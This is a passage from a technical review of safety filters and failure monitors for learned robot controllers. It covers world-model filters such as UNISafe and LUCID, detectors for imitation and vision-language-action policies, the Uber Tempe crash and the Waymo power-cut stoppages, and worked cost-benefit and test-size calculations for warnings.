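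All the original runs had failed, so these replays cannot show how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful run. The blocks were also arranged in nearly the same way every time. The paper acknowledges that the filter would not work reliably on a different tower, although it could detect that the tower was unfamiliar.

### Uncertainty that fades while the error grows

UNISafe relies on ensemble disagreement to reveal bad predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on world models with the same basic design as UNISafe's. They trained five models with different random seeds on each of four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. For each model, they generated 50-step rollouts from the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest.

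To measure the error, they added a decoder that converts latent states into body positions. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting positions with the predicted ones. In rollouts from unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar starts, while the error kept growing.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which rollouts drift towards latent states that the training data cover well. The vanishing car is an extreme case. They base this explanation on two-dimensional plots of the rollouts and present it as an observation. They compared this with Infoprop's ensemble, which predicts from measured joint positions and speeds. Its predictions from an unfamiliar start became erratic and its disagreement stayed high, so a robot could at least detect that something was wrong.

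The researchers picked the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, so the high first reading partly reflects that selection, and we would expect some decline afterwards. The rollouts from familiar starts are cleaner evidence. Their error also grew, but their disagreement stayed low throughout.

The models also overestimated reward, which makes model exploitation more likely. Their reward predictions were accurate when they received new images at every step.

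### When keeping the worst moment helps

UNISafe has some protection against fading uncertainty because the worst moment of a trajectory determines its value. A single transition with uncertainty above the threshold makes the value negative, even if later scores are low. This protection works only if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold before it fades. The table assumes a threshold of 1.0, κ = 1 and a classifier that detects no failure during the trajectory.

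| Case | Scores | Margins | Worst moment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rise crosses the threshold | 1.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.4 | Refuse |
| First rise falls short | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1 | Allow |
| No rise | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | Allow |

In the second and third cases, the predictions could be badly wrong by the last step, but the filter could not detect this. An average would be even worse, because it would give 0.4 in the first case and allow that action too.

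This conclusion is inferred from how the filter calculates its value, because Berger and colleagues did not test UNISafe. A robot in use receives a new image at every step, which stops errors from building up in its estimate of the current state. But the value network learned from rollouts of up to 30 steps without new images. If those rollouts drifted back to familiar, safe states, the network may have learned values that are too high, and new images during use would not correct those values.

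An engineer can check for this by running the world model on recorded action sequences that ended in failures absent from the training data. The score should cross the threshold when the sequence first departs from that data. If the score rises but stays below the threshold, lowering the threshold may help. If it doesn't rise at all, the robot needs another source of warning.

### Correcting the filter from observed errors

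In the slippery area that Cao and Bansal built for a simulated car, UNISafe's score stayed below the threshold until the crash. Their error-correcting filter could respond there because it looks for the lowest safety value around the next prediction, and searches farther from that prediction when recent errors are larger.

For example, suppose the predicted next state has a value of 0.3 and the fallback takes over at 0.2 or below. If recent errors have been small, the lowest value nearby might be 0.28, and the robot continues. If they have been large, the search covers a wider area and might find a value of 0.1, so the fallback takes over.

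Cao and Bansal tested this on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They recorded 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions and replayed them all with four filters, which makes 480 runs:

- **Familiar conditions.** All four filters rescued a significant number of the failed runs.
- **A sudden jerk of the dustpan.** UNISafe and the error-correcting filter both rescued many runs. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, so the ensemble could detect it. The other two filters prevented few failures.
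- **Camera images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second.** The images still looked familiar, and UNISafe responded too weakly. This is where the error-correcting filter had its twofold lead over the best alternative.

In a simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the model's time step, UNISafe failed less often than the other methods, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The error-correcting filter completed the task more often.

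The error-correcting filter takes longer to compute but is still fast enough for a robot that makes 15 decisions a second. However, it can respond only after an error has occurred. Ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the robot acts, but it misses situations that look familiar when the dynamics have changed. A robot could run both checks, although Cao and Bansal did not test them together.

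### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

Even an accurate world model may not be able to predict which of several outcomes will occur. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the result depends on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera images may not show. UNISafe evaluates an action by its expected safety, so it can allow one that usually works but sometimes flips the egg.

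*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) introduces LUCID, which instead judges an action by its worst plausible outcome. One network chooses the action, and a second applies a latent disturbance, a change to the world model's prediction meant to make the outcome as unsafe as possible. The changed prediction must stay close to the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and must lead to states that resemble the training data. Both limits are calibrated on held-out runs.

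The second limit matters because some nearby latent states represent physically impossible situations. In one test, a simulated car randomly drifted sideways, forwards or backwards. LUCID wrongly classified 2% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 76% without the requirement that states resemble the training data.

Seo and Bajcsy then had a simulated arm tilt one block so that a second block slid off it onto a third. They varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without giving the robot these values. Each filter supervised the same policy for 2,000 runs.

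| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average predicted outcome | 45% | 54% |
| Worst of several sampled outcomes | 46% | 50% |
| LUCID without the resemblance limit | 0% | 43% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% |

Sampling a few outcomes helped little, probably because a small sample often misses rare bad outcomes. Without the resemblance limit, the filter prevented every success, and 43% of runs still ended in failure, so being more pessimistic did not necessarily make the robot safer. In trials with a real robot arm serving eggs, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

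LUCID protects against variation that the world model learned from its training data, such as spatulas with more or less friction. The slippery car moved in a way absent from the training data, so a set of outcomes calibrated on familiar runs might well exclude that motion.

### Safe actions that a filter cannot recognise

A filter can also refuse safe actions because the latent state lacks the information needed to tell them from unsafe ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose measuring this by the overlap between safe and unsafe transitions. They divide recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition.

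Suppose there are 100 safe transitions and 10 unsafe ones.

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 4 |

If a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse every recorded unsafe transition, it has to refuse cells B, C and D. It therefore refuses 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. No filter of this kind can refuse fewer, and Mootz and colleagues prove this in general. A single unsafe transition in cell B accounts for half of those 60 refusals.

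The experiment compared three filter designs in a simulated maze where a ball had to reach a goal. A block stood in a random place and was visible only in the camera images. Each filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of unsafe actions, and when it rejected an action, the ball braked.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs that hit a wall |
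|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 1% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 6% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the share of goals reached. It still allowed more wall collisions than the other two designs, which often stopped the ball before it made any progress.

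The trained filters refused far fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap because they did not have to make one decision per cell and could accept a few unsafe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size, and with twice as many latent cells it fell to 0.84–0.86 for the original world model and 0.37 for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many actions a particular filter will refuse.

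To find out what information the latent states had lost, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, and the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the original world model distinguished the scenes in none of the pairs. Adding safety labels to that model's training raised the share to 10%. With the separate encoder, it was 86%.

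The filter on the original world model met its 2% limit overall but accepted 15% of the unsafe actions caused by the block. The conformal bound covers the average over all unsafe actions, just as the alarm for the warehouse robot covered the average over wet and dry floors. Ensemble disagreement could not fix this because, if the encoder gives two scenes the same latent state, every ensemble member that uses that encoder receives the same input for both.

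These results come from one maze and one world model, which learned to predict latent states but not to reconstruct images. UNISafe's world model learns to reconstruct images, so it may retain more of what the camera shows. An engineer can test this with the same kind of scene pairs by photographing the robot's workspace before and after moving only the object that makes an action dangerous, then checking whether the filter's decision changes.

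## Detecting unfamiliar conditions in deployment and choosing a response

When a safety filter refuses an action, the robot has to do something else. UNISafe could hand control to a fallback policy trained for that purpose, but many robots don't have one. Their engineers must choose among simpler responses: slowing down, keeping more distance, switching to a simpler controller, turning back, stopping or asking a person. All of these take time, and any of them can cause an accident if done in the wrong place.

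### How much time each response needs

A warning's lead time is the time between the warning and the harm. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops within one second and one metre. A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 2.9 seconds and 29 metres. If its monitor takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres before it starts to brake.

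Moving aside can be quicker than stopping. A vehicle that can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² needs about 1.4 seconds to shift its path by a metre, whatever its forward speed. That is half the car's stopping time but longer than the warehouse robot's.

| Response | Warning time needed | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Under a second to begin; more time allows a bigger reduction | Fast traffic behind; a machine that needs speed to stay up |
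| Keep more distance | A second or two, and free space | The free space is unfamiliar too, or someone else is moving into it |
| Switch to a simpler controller | One control step, if the simpler controller can still recover | The two controllers have conflicting plans, or share a faulty sensor |
| Turn back | Seconds to minutes, and enough battery | The way back has closed, or the robot cannot see behind it |
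| Stop | Speed divided by deceleration | In moving traffic, in the air, in mid-step |
| Ask a person | Seconds to minutes | The robot cannot wait safely, or nobody is free to answer |

Slowing down early makes the other responses easier. At half the speed, a car brakes to a stop in a quarter of the distance. An engineer can therefore program the robot to slow down on a weak warning and stop only on a stronger one.

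Stopping is often the right default for an arm bolted to a table. But if an arm stops while pouring hot water, the water may keep flowing, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step falls over. Turning back takes the robot over ground it has just covered, where it has good data, but a rover that has rolled down a ledge may be unable to climb back up. A robot that asks a person for help still needs something safe to do until the answer comes.

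### Slowing and keeping clear in navigation

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) had a robot navigate familiar places using a network that predicted collisions from camera images. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed and reconstructed each image. It reconstructed unfamiliar images poorly, so when the reconstruction error passed a threshold, the robot switched to a more cautious planner.

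In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn and colleagues (2017) made the robot's response to uncertainty gradual. They penalized uncertain collision predictions more heavily at higher speeds, so the robot could reduce the penalty by slowing down, without suddenly switching controllers.

Lütjens, Everett and How, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, saw problems with both designs. If a learned policy plans to pass a pedestrian on the left and the cautious controller plans to pass on the right, a blend of the two could drive straight into the pedestrian. Slowing down can also be unsafe, for example on a highway. Their robot instead keeps more distance from pedestrians it finds unfamiliar.

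An ensemble of networks, each run several times with dropout, predicts the probability of a collision for a set of short, straight moves. The robot picks the move with the lowest

λᵥ · variance of the predictions + λ꜀ · mean prediction + λ₉ · time to the goal,

where the three λs are weights that the engineer chooses. Suppose they are 30, 10 and 1, and the robot can pass close to a pedestrian or take a wider path that costs an extra second.

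| Pedestrian | Path | Variance | Mean | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Close | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 s | 6.3 |
| Familiar | Wide | 0.01 | 0.1 | 6 s | 7.3 |
| Unfamiliar | Close | 0.06 | 0.1 | 5 s | 7.8 |
| Unfamiliar | Wide | 0.01 | 0.1 | 6 s | 7.3 |

The robot passes close to the familiar pedestrian and takes a wide path around the unfamiliar one, although the average predicted risk is the same for both.

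Lütjens and colleagues tested this in simulation with one moving obstacle at a time. They disturbed the robot's observations in four ways it had not met in training: adding noise, dropping some observations at random, hiding the obstacle's position and hiding its velocity. Uncertainty rose to between two and seven times its normal level. In three of the four conditions, the robot had fewer collisions than a version that ignored uncertainty, and it had about as many when observations were dropped.

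However, uncertainty did not rise significantly when the researchers replaced cooperative obstacles with ones that did not avoid the robot. The networks may have treated the new behavior as familiar, because even cooperative pedestrians walk straight ahead when far from the robot. Dropout may also have underestimated the uncertainty. Either way, the uncertainty estimates would not have led the robot to give these pedestrians more room.

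Keeping its distance does little to help a legged robot that is at risk of losing its balance, so the humanoid monitor that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2026 switches controllers instead. It has to switch while the robot can still recover. RAPT, another 2026 monitor for humanoids, uses the robot's recent actions and sensor readings of its own movement to predict the next readings. A worn motor should raise the prediction error even if the camera images look normal.

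Off-road vehicles can combine responses. In Kim and colleagues' simulated test, the car both slowed down and drove around the bumps under the stronger penalties on uncertainty.

### Detecting failure in learned manipulation

Many recent robot arms use a policy trained to imitate recordings of people doing a task. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part, and then the policy outputs a new chunk. The policy usually has no dynamics model whose predictions a monitor could check, so the monitor has to rely on other signs of trouble.

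*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two kinds and presents a monitor, Sentinel, with a detector for each. One kind is erratic failure, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, for example by wavering between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The STAC detector catches this by sampling many action chunks at each planning step and measuring how much they differ from the previous plan where the two overlap in time. It adds up these differences over the run and raises a warning when the sum passes a threshold.

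In the other kind of failure, the policy acts consistently but makes no progress on the task, or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. A vision-language model checks for these failures by comparing video of the run with a description of the task. The model took 14 seconds to respond on average, so it is only useful for failures that do not need a quick reaction.

A real robot then pushed a chair in 20 runs, half of which failed.

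| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten failures are too few to establish a detection rate, because catching all ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The benefit of combining detectors is clearer in simulation. Where most failures were of the consistent kind, STAC caught 44% of them and Sentinel caught 93%, though Sentinel's false alarm rate was seven percentage points higher.

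*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing score comes from a network that converts camera features and robot states into values that should look like random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger values than familiar ones. FAIL-Detect raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold that varies over the run.

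When the researchers picked the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. An engineer has to choose a score in advance, so these figures somewhat overstate the accuracy to expect in practice.

Agia and colleagues describe the computation STAC requires as negligible, but Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score. In their simulations, STAC usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. Xu and colleagues tested STAC without the vision-language model.

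FAIL-Detect's false alarms are a more serious problem for deployment. In one test the towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, and in another it was green instead of white or grey. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most of the scores became less accurate, and in some cases they flagged most runs as failures, including most of the successful ones. Xu and colleagues reduced these errors by recalibrating on successful runs from each new setting, but nobody can record such runs for conditions they did not foresee. They also point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning.

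### Monitors for vision-language-action policies

Sampling hundreds of plans is impractical for vision-language-action policies, which can have billions of parameters. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) requires only the plan that the robot was going to use anyway. It compares this plan with the previous one where the two overlap, then divides the difference by how far the robot intends to move.

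Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 12, 14 and 16 centimetres, and the new plan puts it at 12, 11 and 10. The average difference is 3 centimetres and the new plan covers 2 centimetres, so the score is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. A new plan of 12, 14 and 15 centimetres would score 0.11. Plans from good policies also change occasionally, so the monitor smooths the score, keeping 90% of the old value at each step. After a sudden, lasting rise, the smoothed score takes seven planning steps to rise by half the full amount.

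VLA-FAIL also measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's features and those of its training data. This check needs no smoothing, so it can respond sooner. It did better than the comparison of plans when a policy kept repeating a failed action. Together the two checks added at most 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

In a real-world block task, the VLA-FAIL monitor caught 52% of the failures of a policy called X-VLA and raised no false alarms, with thresholds meant to allow 5%. It caught 82% of the failures of π0.5, a policy four times as large. The researchers calibrated the thresholds on only 20 runs, so one unusual run could raise a threshold and hide many failures. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the monitor can miss failures in which the policy confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

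In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) address failures of this kind by measuring progress. They fit a linear formula that estimates how much of the task remains from the internal activations of π0.5. An alarm sounds if the robot falls too far behind the average successful run. If such runs take 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the formula estimates that 60% remains at that point, the robot is 35 percentage points behind.

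The reading takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from video. But a robot that slowed down in response to another warning would also fall behind, so an engineer who combined the two warnings would have to account for the slowdown.

The method can also miss a failure that doesn't delay the robot. When a real arm poured coffee beans, the probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.26, worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much. A spill may not delay the robot either. Yet a probe trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on it, which suggests that 20 runs per task are too few for a reliable result.

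### How early the warnings come

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how many failures each monitor had caught at different stages of a simulated run, with false alarms held to 5%. In the table below, *SAFE* (2025) is a detector that learns from both successful and failed runs. The version of Robometer tested here had received extra training on the same kind of data.

| Monitor | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
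|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, with memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Low figures early in the run are partly unavoidable, because some of the failures had not happened yet. The table shows when the alarm sounded but not how long before or after the failure. The "detection time" in most of these papers has the same limitation, since it counts from the start of the run. A warning at 9.6 seconds is useful if the chair tips over at 12 seconds, but not if it tipped over at 8.

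The cases Xu and colleagues describe suggest that the lead time is often close to zero. FAIL-Detect's score jumped when a part slipped from the gripper or when two arms dropped a hammer between them. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them. Such a warning can stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to prevent the drop. For tasks where the first mistake can cause the damage, the robot needs a filter that checks actions before they are executed.

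### Whether policies trained on more data still need warnings

A policy trained on more data meets fewer unfamiliar situations and can handle many of those it does meet, so unfamiliarity alone is a weaker reason to issue a warning. Agia and colleagues changed the size of the objects in a simulated task where two robots closed a box, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared images with earlier ones raised a false alarm in every successful run.

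Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar weakness with π0.5. They trained several monitors on three tasks and tested them on three others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| What the monitor looks for | Trained on all tasks | Tested on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar camera images | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Unfamiliar internal features | 0.90 | 0.63 |
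| Signs of failure, learned from labelled runs (*SAFE*) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Lack of progress | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Monitors for unfamiliarity became much less useful on new tasks, while monitors for failure or lack of progress remained almost as useful. *SAFE* suggests that this is because the internal features of large policies already contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks.

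Better policies also make false alarms a larger share of all alarms, because they fail less often. If a monitor catches 64% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes, 93% of its alarms are correct when half the runs fail, but only 21% are correct when 2% of runs fail. Operators may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

However, there is strong evidence that current policies still fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks. Its success rate was negligible on four of them, so they kept only the other six. More demonstrations also do not cover every place a robot may go. Senanayake gives the example of a car that meets its first kangaroo in Australia.

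Large policies therefore still need monitoring, but a warning that the policy is failing is more useful than one that the scene looks new. To produce such warnings, *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first detects anything unusual and then uses a vision-language model to discard the harmless cases. Engineers should also test this filter on real failures, because it could discard them too.

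### Knowing when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should question an instruction. A language model plans the robot's next action, and conformal prediction determines whether it needs help:

1. The language model lists several possible next actions as multiple-choice answers, along with "an option not listed here".
2. It gives each answer a probability.
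3. The robot keeps every answer whose probability is above a threshold. The engineer sets this threshold in advance on similar scenes with known correct answers, so that the correct one stays in the set at a chosen rate, such as 90%.
4. If one answer remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.35. Both exceed the threshold and stay in the set, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only the plastic bowl were there, its probability might be 0.92, and the robot would go ahead.

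The robot needs only a one-word answer to learn which bowl this person wants, and more training data would not help. Missing data are a different problem. If the robot has never picked up a slippery glass bowl, the language model may still give "pick up the glass bowl" a probability of 0.92, in which case KnowNo would let the robot proceed, and it might drop the bowl. Even if the robot did ask, the answer "the glass one" would not teach it how to grip glass. It would need someone to take over or show it how.

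The 90% rate also applies only to scenes like those used for calibration. Xu and colleagues note that KnowNo was not designed to detect failures in a policy's movements. A robot in someone's home needs to check both what the person wants and whether its policy can do it.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its software detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her for a time as a bicycle.

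Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as a new, stationary object even though she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Uber had also programmed it not to brake fully if braking could no longer prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

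The repeated changes of label could have served as a warning that the software could not reliably classify what its sensors detected. When it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 52 metres away. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needed 28 metres to stop, so even after a one-second delay it could have stopped about 4 metres short of her. Braking hard at every change of label would cause many unnecessary stops, but slowing down while the label keeps changing would be much less disruptive.

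Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle what the software could not. The Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its operators. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact would have been too late even for an attentive driver.

### The San Francisco power cut

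On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic signals out across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

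A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 40 people each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 80. If 100 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that sends a request at that point waits seven and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

Unfamiliar conditions often affect many robots at once, so an engineer who plans staffing from the average number of requests will miss this problem. A test with a single car would miss it too, because that car would get its answer within seconds. It is safer to test how the whole fleet responds to a shared event, and to give each car a fallback if no answer comes, such as pulling over before it blocks the junction.

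Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That would reduce the backlog of requests in the next power cut, but another kind of event affecting the whole fleet could still cause a backlog.

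## Judging how much safety the warning adds

Any warning, like Waymo's confirmation requests, has downsides even if it makes the robot safer. Its safety value is the harm it averts minus the downsides of acting on it. An accurate detector may therefore not be worth installing if unfamiliar conditions are rare or the fallback seldom helps.

### Calculating the value

The value depends on five rates and two costs.

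| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b | Share of runs that meet unfamiliar conditions | 2% |
| d | Detection rate: share of those runs that trigger a warning | 90% |
| α | False alarm rate: share of the other runs that trigger a warning | 5% |
| f | Share of the detected cases that would have ended in failure | 50% |
| r | Share of those failures that the fallback prevents | 80% |
| H | Cost of a failure | |
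| C | Cost of an intervention | |

The average value per run is

b · d · f · r · H − (b · d + (1 − b) · α) · C.

In 1,000 runs, the robot meets unfamiliar conditions in 20, and the detector catches 18 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms in the other 980 runs, so the robot intervenes 67 times. Nine of the 18 detected cases would have ended in failure, and the fallback prevents 80% of those failures, or 7.2. The warning is worth using if a failure is more than 67/7.2, or about 9.3, times as bad as an intervention.

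Suppose these are runs of a warehouse robot and each intervention takes two minutes of work, so interventions take 134 minutes per 1,000 runs. If each failure is a fallen pallet that takes an hour to clear up, the warning saves 432 minutes, a net gain of about five hours. The warning isn't worth having if each failure is a dropped parcel that takes five minutes to deal with, because it then saves only 36 minutes.

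### Which input matters most

The next table halves one input at a time.

| Input halved | Interventions | Failures averted | Interventions per failure averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Unfamiliar runs, from 2% to 1% | 58.5 | 3.6 | 16.3 |
| Detection rate, from 90% to 45% | 58 | 3.6 | 16.1 |
| False alarm rate, from 5% to 2.5% | 42.5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Detected cases that would have failed, from 50% to 25% | 67 | 3.6 | 18.6 |
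| Failures the fallback prevents, from 80% to 40% | 67 | 3.6 | 18.6 |

A weaker fallback does slightly more damage than a weaker detector, because the robot still pays for the interventions that don't help.

Perfect detection would lower the number of interventions per failure averted (last column) only from 9.3 to 8.6, while cutting false alarms to 1% would lower it to 3.9. The share of unfamiliar runs often matters most, because it can differ between sites by a factor of hundreds. The robot intervenes 72 times for each failure averted when 2 runs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and about 1,400 times when 1 in 10,000 is. The same detector could therefore be useful on a robot that enters a different home every day and a nuisance in a factory where little changes.

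These averages are a poor guide to setting the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would increase detection from 90% to 95% and false alarms from 5% to 10%. The robot would detect one more unfamiliar run and give 49 more false alarms. Those 50 extra interventions would avert 0.4 failures, or one failure per 125 interventions, so the change is worthwhile only if a failure is worse than 125 interventions.

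The calculation also assumes that the fallback never causes an accident. If stopping causes an accident in 2% of false alarms, the 49 false alarms add about one failure, and the warning still prevents a net 6.2 failures. But if only 2 runs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the warning prevents 0.7 failures and causes 1.0, so it makes the robot less safe.

### Estimating the inputs

Once the robot acts on its warnings, nobody can observe which runs would have failed without them. Engineers can estimate the share of runs with warnings that would have failed by first letting the detector log warnings while the robot ignores them, if a failure would do little harm or a person can step in. Someone also has to review the runs without warnings to find unfamiliar conditions that the detector missed.

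Small counts make the result uncertain. If engineers find 20 unfamiliar runs in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be between 12 and 31 per 1,000. The warning then breaks even if a failure is about 14 times as bad as an intervention at the lower rate, or about 7 times as bad at the higher rate.

The rates also describe only the conditions that engineers have recorded. Rudner and Toner point out that nobody can verify in advance how well a system will estimate its chances of success in untested conditions. Mathematical guarantees for this currently rest on unrealistic assumptions, so Rudner and Toner consider carefully designed tests the best available evidence.

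### Designing a fair test

The obvious comparison is with the same robot without the warning. If half of all unfamiliar runs fail and no familiar runs do, the robot in the example fails 10 times in 1,000 runs without the warning and 2.8 times with it.

Some of that improvement may come from added caution alone, so the test also needs a robot that is equally cautious but has no detector. A robot that intervened in 67 runs picked at random would catch 1.3 of the unfamiliar ones and prevent about 0.5 failures. A stricter comparison is a robot that always drives a little more slowly and loses the same amount of working time. If that robot failed 4 times, the detector would account for only 1.2 of the 7.2 failures prevented.

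The test should count unfinished tasks separately from successes and failures, because a robot can avoid failing by not moving. If every intervention ends the task, the robot finishes 932 tasks with the warning and 990 without it. UNISafe involved the same trade-off between avoiding failures and finishing tasks.

People who did not build the detector should choose the unfamiliar conditions, because a developer who has spent months on images of wet floors will tend to test on wet floors. Sinha and colleagues describe the usual tests as simple, such as giving a motorway planner a roundabout, switching the lighting from day to night or replacing cups with bowls. They call for shared benchmarks whose held-out scenarios are closer to the failures a mature robot would meet in varied use.

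Staging unfamiliar conditions also saves a lot of testing. Engineers would need about 1,900 ordinary runs with the warning and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.28%. In unfamiliar conditions alone, the failure rate drops from 50% to 14%, and about 25 runs with the warning and 25 without it would be enough. Engineers would still need ordinary runs to measure false alarms.

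### How many runs without a failure are enough

If a robot fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, this chance has to be at most 5% when p is 0.01:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The robot therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs and a limit of one in a million requires about three million.

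The test is hard to pass even for a good robot. One that fails in 0.5% of runs has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one that fails in 0.1% has a 74% chance. Engineers can plan a longer test that allows for some failures. With one failure, 473 runs support the same 1% limit, and with two failures, 628 runs do. They have to choose the length beforehand, because if they restarted the count after each failure, almost any robot would eventually complete 299 runs in a row without one.

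A clean record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how often the robot fails in unfamiliar conditions. At the rate in the example, 300 runs in ordinary use include about six in unfamiliar conditions. Six runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% in those conditions. Collecting 300 runs in unfamiliar conditions through ordinary use would take about 15,000 runs in total.

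The runs must also be independent. Sinha and colleagues note that a vehicle usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip, although its training data mix many kinds. Suppose engineers stage 20 runs in each of 15 unfamiliar conditions, and the robot either succeeds in all 20 runs of a condition or fails in all 20. The 300 runs then provide only 15 independent results, and a perfect score is compatible with failure in up to 18% of such conditions.

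### Testing the whole robot or its parts

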